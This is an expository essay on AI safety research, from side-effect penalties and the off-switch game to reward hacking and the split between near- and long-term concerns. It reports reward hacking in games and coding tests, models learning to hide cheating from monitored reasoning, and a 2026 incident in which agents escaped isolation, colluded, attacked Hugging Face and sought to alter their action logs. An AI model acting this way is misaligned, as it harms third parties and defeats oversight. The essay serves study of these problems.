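Exploration is risky because a learning program has to try actions whose results it doesn't know. Engineers can program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, but nobody can list every dangerous action for a program that runs a power grid. The paper suggested exploring in simulations, or only in situations that a trusted backup program could recover from. A little prior knowledge also makes exploration safer, as when someone who wants to learn about tigers buys a book about them instead of a tiger.

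Changed conditions are most dangerous when a program does not detect them. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones but is often still highly confident in its answers. One remedy is to give some training examples more weight. If noisy recordings make up 1% of the training data but 50% of the recordings the program will process in use, each noisy example should count fifty times. This works only if the correct answer for a given recording stays the same in the new setting, which designers cannot test without labelled examples from that setting. It also fails if the training data contain no noisy recordings.

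### Paying for side effects

A designer who worries about the vase can subtract points for breaking it. But an office contains many other things to break, and nobody can list them all. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered a general penalty for changing the world. In its simplest form, the robot maximises

$$R - \lambda d$$

where *R* is the reward for the task, *d* measures how far the world has changed from some baseline, and λ sets how much the change counts.

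As an invented example, suppose delivering a box is worth 10 points, minus one for every minute of travel. The direct route takes one minute but breaks a vase, and the detour around it takes three. Each object moved or broken adds 1 to *d*.

| Plan | *R* | *d* | Score if λ = 1 | Score if λ = 5 | Score if λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 9 | 2 | 7 | −1 | −7 |
| Detour | 7 | 1 | 6 | 2 | −1 |
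| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot takes the detour only when λ is between 2 and 7. With a smaller penalty it breaks the vase, and with a larger one it leaves the box where it is.

Choosing the baseline is harder. If the robot compares the office with how it looked when the task began, it also loses points for changes that people make. When somebody puts a mug on a desk, the robot can raise its score by taking the mug away.

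The obvious correction is to compare the office with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. This removes the penalty for the mug, but standing still can also cause harm. A robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. The baseline then includes a dropped box, so the robot receives no penalty for dropping one.

Yudkowsky raised a further problem, which he called offsets, in the slides for his talk *AI Alignment*. Suppose a machine cures a patient of cancer. The patient would have died if the machine had done nothing, so it can reduce its penalty by making sure the patient dies anyway. Victoria Krakovna and others at DeepMind later reproduced this in a simulation. Their agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off the end of a conveyor belt, and then put it back on the belt. The incentive disappears if the baseline moves forward after every step,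 so that the agent compares each action only with doing nothing from that moment on.

The result also depends on how the program describes the world. A spinning fan changes constantly if the program records the position of its blades, but not if it records only that the fan is on. Penalising the robot's influence instead of its effects has similar difficulties. By one standard measure, a button that cuts the power to a million homes gives the robot only one bit of influence, because the robot can only press it or leave it alone. A robot might also break a vase to rid itself of the power to break it later.

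Adding terms that rule out bad behaviour, as LeCun proposed, was therefore harder than his comparison with car brakes suggested, even for an office-cleaning robot. But designers could find these faults in simulations and fix some of them, as he expected.

### The boat that never finished

Reward hacking often begins with a measure that works well until a machine tries to maximise it, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. A cleaning robot normally uses more bleach when it cleans more, but if its reward depends on how much bleach it uses, it can increase its reward by pouring bleach down the drain.

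In December 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei gave a real example in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*. They had trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course, and assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets repeatedly, just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the race, but its score was on average 20% higher than that of human players.

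The program had not failed to learn. It had found a better way to score points than the people who played the game, and the score was all it had to learn from. As DeepMind (2020) explained, the game gave rewards along the way to a goal, and those rewards changed the best strategy. Andrew Ng, Stuart Russell and a colleague had shown in 1999 how to avoid this. Give each position a value Φ, and make the bonus for a move equal to the change in that value (leaving out discounting):

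$$\text{bonus} = \Phi(\text{new position}) - \Phi(\text{old position})$$

A boat that returns to its starting point has then gained and lost equal amounts, so circling earns nothing. This solves the boat's problem because the goal, crossing the finish line, is easy to state and measure, but it doesn't help when a designer can't measure the goal, as with a clean office or an honest answer.

OpenAI suggested letting the program imitate human players, giving it feedback from people, or training it on many games so that it could infer the usual goal of such games. None of these was certain to work. For example, a program might learn from racing games that leaving the road brings only a small penalty, then apply that lesson where a crash would be serious.

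*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) later made the problem more precise. It proves that if a substitute measure and a true objective rank policies differently, and neither gives every policy the same score, then some change of policy raises the substitute and lowers the true objective. This holds when a program can choose from all possible policies, including random ones. With a limited set of policies there may be no such change, and where one exists, the theorem does not show that a program will find it.

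*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested nine faulty rewards in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, blood-sugar control and an Atari game. In one traffic simulation, a program controlled a car joining a motorway and earned reward for the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks let the car join, but larger ones stopped it on the slip road, where it did not slow the others down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the stopped car never finished its journey. More capable programs often scored better on the faulty reward and worse on the true one. This supports Bostrom's worry more directly than CoastRunners does, since it shows that a faulty objective can become more harmful as a program becomes more capable.

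### A robot that has reason to let people stop it

In the earlier off-switch calculation, the machine was certain of its objective, so the person with the switch could only get in its way. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues including Russell, examined what would change if the machine's objective was whatever the person wanted, but it was unsure what that was.

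In the game, a robot is considering an action that has some value *U* to a person. The person knows whether the action is good, but the robot has only an estimate. The robot can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or presses the off switch, which gives a value of 0.

Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. The expected values are

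$$\text{act at once: } 0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times (-20) = 4$$

$$\text{wait: } 0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 8$$

The robot gains by waiting because the person will stop it only when the action is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad.

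Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

$$0.8 \times 10 \times (1-e) + 0.2 \times (-20) \times e = 8 - 12e$$

This falls below 4 when *e* is more than one third, and the robot then does better by ignoring the person. Sometimes people would want it to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

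The more confident the robot is, the fewer mistakes it will tolerate:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate above which it ignores the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain its action is good gains nothing by waiting, and will override anyone who might make even a rare mistake. If it is wrong and the action is really worth −20, it will override a person who is right. Making the robot as unsure as possible does not solve this, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless. The more actions it can choose from, the more usefulness designers give up to make it willing to wait.

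Other researchers changed the game's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allowed the robot any belief and the person any pattern of error, and found that five statistics determine the robot's choice. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) dropped the assumption that the person knows everything the robot knows. The robot then sometimes avoids shutdown even though the person is perfectly rational, because it has seen something the person hasn't that makes its action good. This weakens the original result for machines that know far more than people do, which is where people would need it most.

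MIRI objected instead that a robot that has learned all it can about what people want no longer expects to learn anything from their attempts to stop it. If it learned in the wrong way, it will be confidently mistaken and resist correction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged part of this problem, writing that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it could, and then decide. Their result shows that a machine built to pursue a goal need not resist shutdown, but it holds only if the machine's uncertainty about what people want is accurate and lasts.

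### What the word "accident" left out

Machine-learning researchers could test the problems in the 2016 paper with methods they already used. The paper suggested simple experiments for each problem, such as giving a program its reward in only a random 10% of episodes and seeing whether it learns nearly as fast as it does when rewarded in every episode. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) called the problems "very practical". Karnofsky (2016), in a post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote that his foundation was "very excited" about the paper, but disclosed that four of its authors were friends and technical advisers of the foundation. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a practical guide, called it a "landmark paper".

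MIRI was also polite about the paper at first. A newsletter carried by the Future of Life Institute called it a "very promising" research agenda. But MIRI's own *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* focused instead on problems that "almost any sufficiently advanced AI system" would face, because nobody had a working design for a smarter-than-human machine to study. A month after the Google paper, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) set out eight research areas closer to ordinary machine learning in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, but they still asked what would keep systems aligned as they became more intelligent and autonomous.

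By 2022 Yudkowsky was complaining that the field avoided the problems that would kill people and worked on those where success was easier. He meant problems such as machines that could deceive their makers, and methods that work on weak systems but fail on strong ones. The complaint is only partly fair to the 2016 paper. Amodei and colleagues considered a robot that hides when people are around, and programs that tamper with the source of their own reward. They also suggested leaving deliberate loopholes as "trip wires" to catch a cheating program, and warned that a capable enough one might recognise the trap and avoid it. But they had no solution to this, and such problems were the least suited to experiments in 2016, when no program could plan a deception.

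Critics who studied present harms made the opposite complaint, that the paper took too narrow a view of systems already in use. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared three of the five problems with real failures. (Deborah Raji had also worked on the repeat of the "Gender Shades" test.) In one of these, a self-driving Uber killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Its software failed to identify her as she crossed outside a crosswalk, and the operator who was supposed to be watching the road was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could check on operators but rarely did. American accident investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

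Their second car was a Tesla whose driver died when it crashed into a lorry in Florida in 2016. He could have overridden the system at any time, so the car had a working off switch, but the system had not kept him alert enough to use it. An off-switch game assumes that the person is paying attention.

Raji and Dobbe also described a program for advising on cancer treatment, which a Texas hospital had commissioned from IBM for $62 million. Privacy law kept the developers from using patient records, so the program learned from guidelines and journal articles. When a promising drug appeared with results from only 55 patients, four of them with lung cancer, doctors changed their guidelines, but the program did not change its advice. This resembles the oversight problem in the 2016 paper, but recognizing the resemblance would not have given the developers patient records. Raji and Dobbe thought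 such volatile medical decisions might be unsuitable for machine learning.

Their sharpest objection is to the definition of an accident, which compares what a system does with what its designer intended. A designer can get the intended result and still harm someone else. When Netflix released viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations, the company stood to gain, but subscribers risked losing their privacy. Similarly, Northpointe defended its COMPAS scores as working properly, so the difference in false positive rates that ProPublica found was not an accident in this sense. The 2016 paper also assumed that programs that only give people recommendations usually have limited potential for harm, and COMPAS only gave recommendations.

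Amodei and colleagues had strongly supported work on fairness, privacy and policy, and listed them as separate subjects. That division of labour was reasonable for six computer scientists but less reasonable for a whole field, because no one working on safe exploration would have been responsible for Uber's managers. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) argued that research on safety, on fairness and on autonomous machines had each turned a social danger into a technical problem without much contact with the others. Roel Dobbe was still making this argument in 2025, in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*.

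### From small test worlds to coding agents

Researchers soon built test environments of the kind proposed in the paper. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), from DeepMind, is a set of simple games in which a program moves around a small grid. In some of them, the program receives a visible reward, while a hidden score measures whether it behaves as the designers wanted. Two standard learning programs did well on the visible reward and badly on the hidden score. This was unsurprising, since neither was designed to handle the difference, but other researchers could now use the games to test whether a new method did better.

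Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers on AI safety and found that the number published each year had grown since 2016. They attribute this partly to the spread of deep learning, so the 2016 paper doesn't account for all of the growth. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy or unusual data, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, which includes whether a machine will accept correction. They conclude that safety research is much broader than work on existential risk. Their figures also give some support to Yudkowsky's complaint, because researchers worked most on the problems closest to ordinary engineering. But the review only covered papers up to November 2023, and it left out most unpublished papers and the web forums where MIRI's circle wrote.

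*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that a later survey expanded the agenda to include the monitoring of systems in use and their effects on society. Amodei and Olah left to help found Anthropic in 2021. Christiano started a research centre the same year, and METR began as one of its teams.

Reward hacking turned out to be the most persistent of the five problems. Companies began training language models to write software by rewarding them when their code passed automatic tests, and some models learned to cheat the tests instead of fixing the code. In 2025 OpenAI reported that punishing a model for mentioning such plans in its written reasoning did not stop most of the cheating, and that the model mostly learned not to mention the plans.

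In July 2026, OpenAI agents trying to pass a test did serious harm outside the laboratory when they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the incident. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could attack software and had meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

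Some of the tasks in the test were unintentionally impossible, and agents given these tasks began looking for other ways to get a passing score. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the automatic scorer worked, not at stealing the answers. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway. Agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their actions, because they expected the scorer to check for cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set up that check.

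METR's team had six days at OpenAI's offices. It had so much material that it left much of the analysis to AI agents, which it called often unreliable, so its account of the agents' reasons is an interpretation. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, though METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted.

In CoastRunners, a program that had no concept of racing found a loophole by trial and error. The agents of 2026 could describe what their makers wanted, and they worked together to get around it. Bostrom had expected much the same of a superintelligence, though these agents were far less capable. They sought information and access in order to get a passing score, which is a limited case of instrumental convergence. METR's account does not suggest that they pursued power for its own sake or tried to avoid being switched off.

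The incident was an accident by the 2016 definition, and it combined several of the paper's problems. The agents were gaming a score, a company with no part in the test suffered the side effects, and people could not read the records fast enough to supervise the agents. Raji and Dobbe's criticism also applies, since the faulty tasks and failed isolation were mistakes in how people organised the test.

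It is still unclear why the agents chased scores. A test does not normally train the agents that take it, so passing would have earned them no reward. They may have picked up the habit in earlier training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to examine whether particular training runs reinforce such behaviour, and whether a developer's planned remedies would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

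## Attempts to end the split between near-term and long-term concerns

In August 2016 the Future of Life Institute published an interview with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum about "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Amodei thought the distinction between near-term and long-term AI was unnecessary because the problems in the paper mattered for both present and future systems. He added that people from both camps had praised the paper. Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, used it as an example in his 2018 proposal for reconciling the camps.

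### Baum's new dividing line

Baum first asked what had drawn people to each side. Some futurists wanted to build a general intelligence because they considered it the grandest goal in their field, and accepted that their work might have no practical use for years. Others cared most about the long-run future and came to AI because it might change that future. AI competed for their attention with nuclear war and global warming, rather than with biased software.

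Baum noted that people object to racial bias in court because they think everyone counts equally. He found it ironic that the same principle leads some futurists to neglect this bias, because they also count everyone who will ever live and doubt that today's risk scores will matter much to most of those people.

Most AI researchers were presentists because they preferred systems they could build and test. Many also thought the social effects of their work were somebody else's job. Those who did study social effects usually chose present ones, partly because politicians wanted to hear about them.

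Each camp therefore contained people who cared mainly about the technology and people who cared mainly about what it did to society. Baum proposed that they regroup accordingly. "Intellectualists" would develop AI for its own sake, and "societalists" would develop it for society's benefit. The old and new divisions cut across each other:

| | Interested in present AI | Interested in far more capable AI |
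|---|---|---|
| Intellectualist | An engineer who wants a more accurate image classifier | A researcher who wants to build general intelligence because nobody has |
| Societalist | Kate Crawford | Nick Bostrom |

Crawford and Bostrom would then be on the same side. Baum rewrote a passage from Crawford's *New York Times* article so that it attacked "intellectual triumphalism" instead of worry about superintelligence.

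He suggested three things societalists could do together. They could make it normal for AI researchers to care about social effects, starting with present problems such as discrimination and the safety of medical software, because people are easier to persuade about these. If the habit lasted, the same researchers would care about the effects of more powerful systems when those arrived. Societalists could also work on technical problems that arise at any level of capability, such as those in Amodei's paper. Finally, they could support policies on present AI that would help later. Such policies give lawyers a reason to learn the technology and governments a reason to hire people who understand it.

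The proposal assumes that researchers who try to benefit society usually succeed. OpenAI's founders had that aim and still added to the race to build general AI. Baum also mentioned the idea of wording laws broadly enough to stay current, for example by requiring developers to choose the design that benefits society more. Northpointe and ProPublica could both have accepted that rule and still disagreed about COMPAS.

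### Four questions instead of two camps

*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) called the division between near-term and long-term perspectives a mistake and argued that the connections between them deserved more attention. It described near-term issues as "immediate or imminent challenges" and longer-term ones as less certain. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh ran two Cambridge centres, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

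Preference training, which went from simulated robots to chatbots, is one later example of a connection between near-term and long-term concerns. Institutions can also connect the two. If courts get used to accepting secret formulas that come with a written warning, as Wisconsin's did in Eric Loomis's case, they may treat much more powerful programs the same way. But work on one problem won't necessarily solve the other. Making COMPAS's formula public would have helped Loomis but would not have shown how to control a superintelligence.

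In 2020, Carina Prunkl of Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Jess Whittlestone of the Leverhulme Centre objected to the terms in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*. They pointed out that writers often defined "near-term" and "long-term" by different standards. For example, the policy researcher Miles Brundage had defined near-term issues as those society was "grappling with today", and long-term issues as those that arise only once AI is far more advanced, or arise much more then. An effect that today's AI will have on people in fifty years fits neither definition.

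Prunkl and Whittlestone separated four things that people had been running together:

- *Capabilities*: does the problem come from current systems or much more advanced ones?
- *Impacts*: does the researcher study immediate effects or effects much further in the future?
- *Certainty*: how well do people understand the problem?
- *Extremity*: does the researcher consider effects of every size, or give priority to the largest?

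Each is a matter of degree. Applied to three cases, they give the following:

| | Biased risk scores | Lasting political effects of present AI | Misaligned superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current | Current | Far beyond current |
| Impacts | Mostly immediate | Possibly over generations | Permanent |
| Certainty | Fairly high, since people have measured the error rates | Low for the long-run effects, higher for the systems themselves | Low |
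| Extremity | Serious for the people scored | Possibly a whole country or more | Everyone |

Suppose a government uses today's facial recognition and message-scanning software to identify its opponents early, and no opposition party ever forms again. A futurist in Baum's sense would overlook this case because the software is ordinary. A presentist might study the wrongful arrests but leave out the effects over the next fifty years, because nobody can measure them yet. Neither camp has a clear reason to treat the case as its own, because the technology already exists, as it does for the risk scores, but the harm could be on the scale feared from superintelligence. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected such questions. They asked, for instance, whether injustices from current algorithms could make inequality irreversible, and how software that relies on large amounts of data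 might change what people expect of privacy.

Even the first column depends on how far ahead a researcher looks. A longer prison sentence may still affect the defendant's children decades later.

Prunkl and Whittlestone also thought the labels led people to talk past each other. For example, Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom with a survey about when superintelligence would arrive, although they disagreed about whether work on it was important and feasible yet. Researchers could avoid this by stating which systems and effects they meant and what they were assuming.

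### Agreeing on a policy but not on the reasons

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, who worked on AI policy, proposed in 2021 that the camps cooperate without settling their differences. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People can agree to protect an endangered species, for example, even if some value the animal for itself and others want it for medical research. Stix and Maas argued that the two AI communities could likewise support selected policies together while keeping their own reasons for doing so.

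People worried about discrimination and people worried about loss of control could both support a law that requires companies to let outside auditors test their systems. The first group would want the auditors to compare error rates between groups, and the second would want them to look for deception. But after the law passed, they would disagree again about what the auditors should test first and how much of the budget each test should get. Almost anyone could sign the 2015 open letter, but it also left such priorities unsettled.

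### Conflicts that remain

All these proposals face the objection that people in the two camps understand each other well enough and want different things. A university with money for only one new post has to choose between a fairness researcher and someone who studies superintelligence, even if both camps agree on definitions.

Some of the disagreement is about values. Prunkl and Whittlestone acknowledged that a person who believes in helping the worst-off first will probably work on social justice whatever they think about uncertain or extreme risks. Such a person could accept every factual claim in *Superintelligence* and still have different priorities from Bostrom.

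Measures against one harm can also make another worse. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic speech from language models have biased them against marginalised groups. They also describe an unresolved conflict over the open release of models, since restricting it to prevent misuse may put AI out of reach of people who cannot pay.

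Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour cooperation on shared research problems, but they write that some disagreements should survive because they reflect legitimate differences in values. They left funding, lobbying and political philosophy out of their study, although they think such influences may be the main causes of open hostility between the fields.

The objection is right about money and power, but the clarifications are still useful. Etzioni's dispute with Bostrom did involve a misunderstanding, and the table shows the neglected middle case only because it separates the dimensions. Clearer terms can also help a funder understand its options.

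### Did the split close?

The newer names for the two sides, "AI safety" and "AI ethics", don't match "long-term" and "near-term" exactly, since much safety research is about current systems.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who wrote papers with whom. They used keyword lists and a language model to narrow 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 to 6,442 on safety or ethics. They classified papers that matched only safety keywords as pure safety and papers that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics. Only 609 papers, or 9.5%, matched keywords from both lists.

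They then mapped collaborations among the 4,564 researchers who had written at least two of these papers. They found that 83.1% of collaborations took place within safety or within ethics. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers alone.

These percentages show what the main result leaves out. If 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations are with each other, there are about 2.8 of them for every collaboration between safety and ethics. The ethics figure gives about 2.1. The overall share is then

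$$\frac{2.8 + 2.1}{2.8 + 2.1 + 1} \approx 83\%$$

This reproduces the published figure without counting any collaboration that involved an author with mixed interests, and such authors made up 51% of the network. The 83.1% is good evidence that specialists in one field rarely write with specialists in the other, since random pairing would give only about 50%, but it does not mean that four-fifths of all collaborations stay inside one field. A single keyword from the other list was enough to make an author "mixed", so the 51% probably overstates how many people work on both.

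Roytburg and Miller also found that a few people connected the fields. Of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers, 58.0% ran through the best-connected 1% of authors. They conclude that the connection is fragile. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of this concentration comes from how co-authorship works in general. Their clearest evidence of separation is that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were linked within five steps, compared with 21.5% under random labels. The gap is moderate, and the study doesn't count citations or papers outside the twelve conferences.

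Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined what papers said about the other field. They collected 3,555, divided almost equally between safety and ethics, and had a language model score the full texts. The scores measured how seriously each paper engaged with the other field's views and how far it combined the concerns of both. The model could score all but 19 of the papers:

| Type | Papers |
|---|---|
| Disengagement: little engagement and little combination | 95.4% |
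| Coexistence: some combination, little engagement | 72 papers |
| Bridging: both | 59 papers |
| Confrontation: engagement in order to reject | 32 papers |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the conflict, but their scores cannot show whether an omission was deliberate. A paper on noisy training data would count as disengaged even if it left out Crawford and Bostrom only because they were irrelevant to its topic. The scores are also uncertain, because agreement between the researchers and the model was only moderate at first and improved after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores.

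About 1.5% of ethics papers were confrontational, compared with 0.3% of safety papers. Papers that engaged with the other side often discussed human values, such as whose values a system should learn. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with protecting systems against deliberate attacks, though about a fifth of the disengaged papers did. Cooperation on technical safeguards, which Baum had hoped for, was therefore much rarer than discussion of principles.

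### Changing what "safety" means

Other researchers have tried to weaken the division by defining AI safety more broadly. In their 2025 review *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warned that equating the field with existential risk could exclude researchers who come to safety for other reasons, and could lead people who reject predictions of extinction to resist safety measures in general. They preferred to treat AI safety as a continuation of safety work in fields such as aviation and medicine.

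Their review supports this, but partly because of how they searched. They looked for AI papers that used forms of the words "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" brings in a lot of ordinary work on unreliable data. They did not search for "fairness" or "bias", so the review shows that safety research is varied, but not that it has merged with ethics research.

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini asked which definition of AI safety would best explain what familiar safety research has in common and also help reduce harm. A definition limited to future catastrophes is poorly suited to reducing harm, because a government that consults only "safety" experts may miss ways to prevent discrimination or surveillance. They also rejected defining the field by engineering methods, because that would exclude Bostrom's theoretical arguments.

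Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety as reducing harm of any kind from AI. This puts Bostrom and Buolamwini in the same field, but it leaves out some of what ethics researchers care about. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that questions about legitimate power, or justice for people AI has already harmed, are often not about reducing harm. Loomis's complaint that he could not check a secret formula would have had force even if the formula had been perfectly accurate. A shared name would also not by itself change who gets grants.

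### What researchers told interviewers

In August 2026 Bo and colleagues published a survey of 93 experts and interviews with 17. They mainly wanted to know why so few researchers study AI's effects with human participants, but they also found that researchers from different disciplines largely agreed about which dangers were serious. The researchers rated both biased decisions and human extinction as higher risks than the other scenarios they were given. They disagreed more about methods. Technical researchers valued studies with human participants less than social researchers did, and collaborated across disciplines the least.

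This agreement may not be typical. Bo and colleagues found most of their participants through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists to bring the fields together, so people who wanted nothing to do with the other side were less likely to take part. Even in this group, a governance researcher complained that "the safety groups have money and presence", and another participant called the conference's opportunities for contact superficial.

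The interviews also show how money can keep researchers from combining computational and social methods. One researcher estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another lost a grant and had to abandon a planned $300,000 study of how people interact with AI. A doctoral student whose adviser cared only about better benchmark scores and general AI described slipping social questions into a thesis made to look like ordinary AI work.
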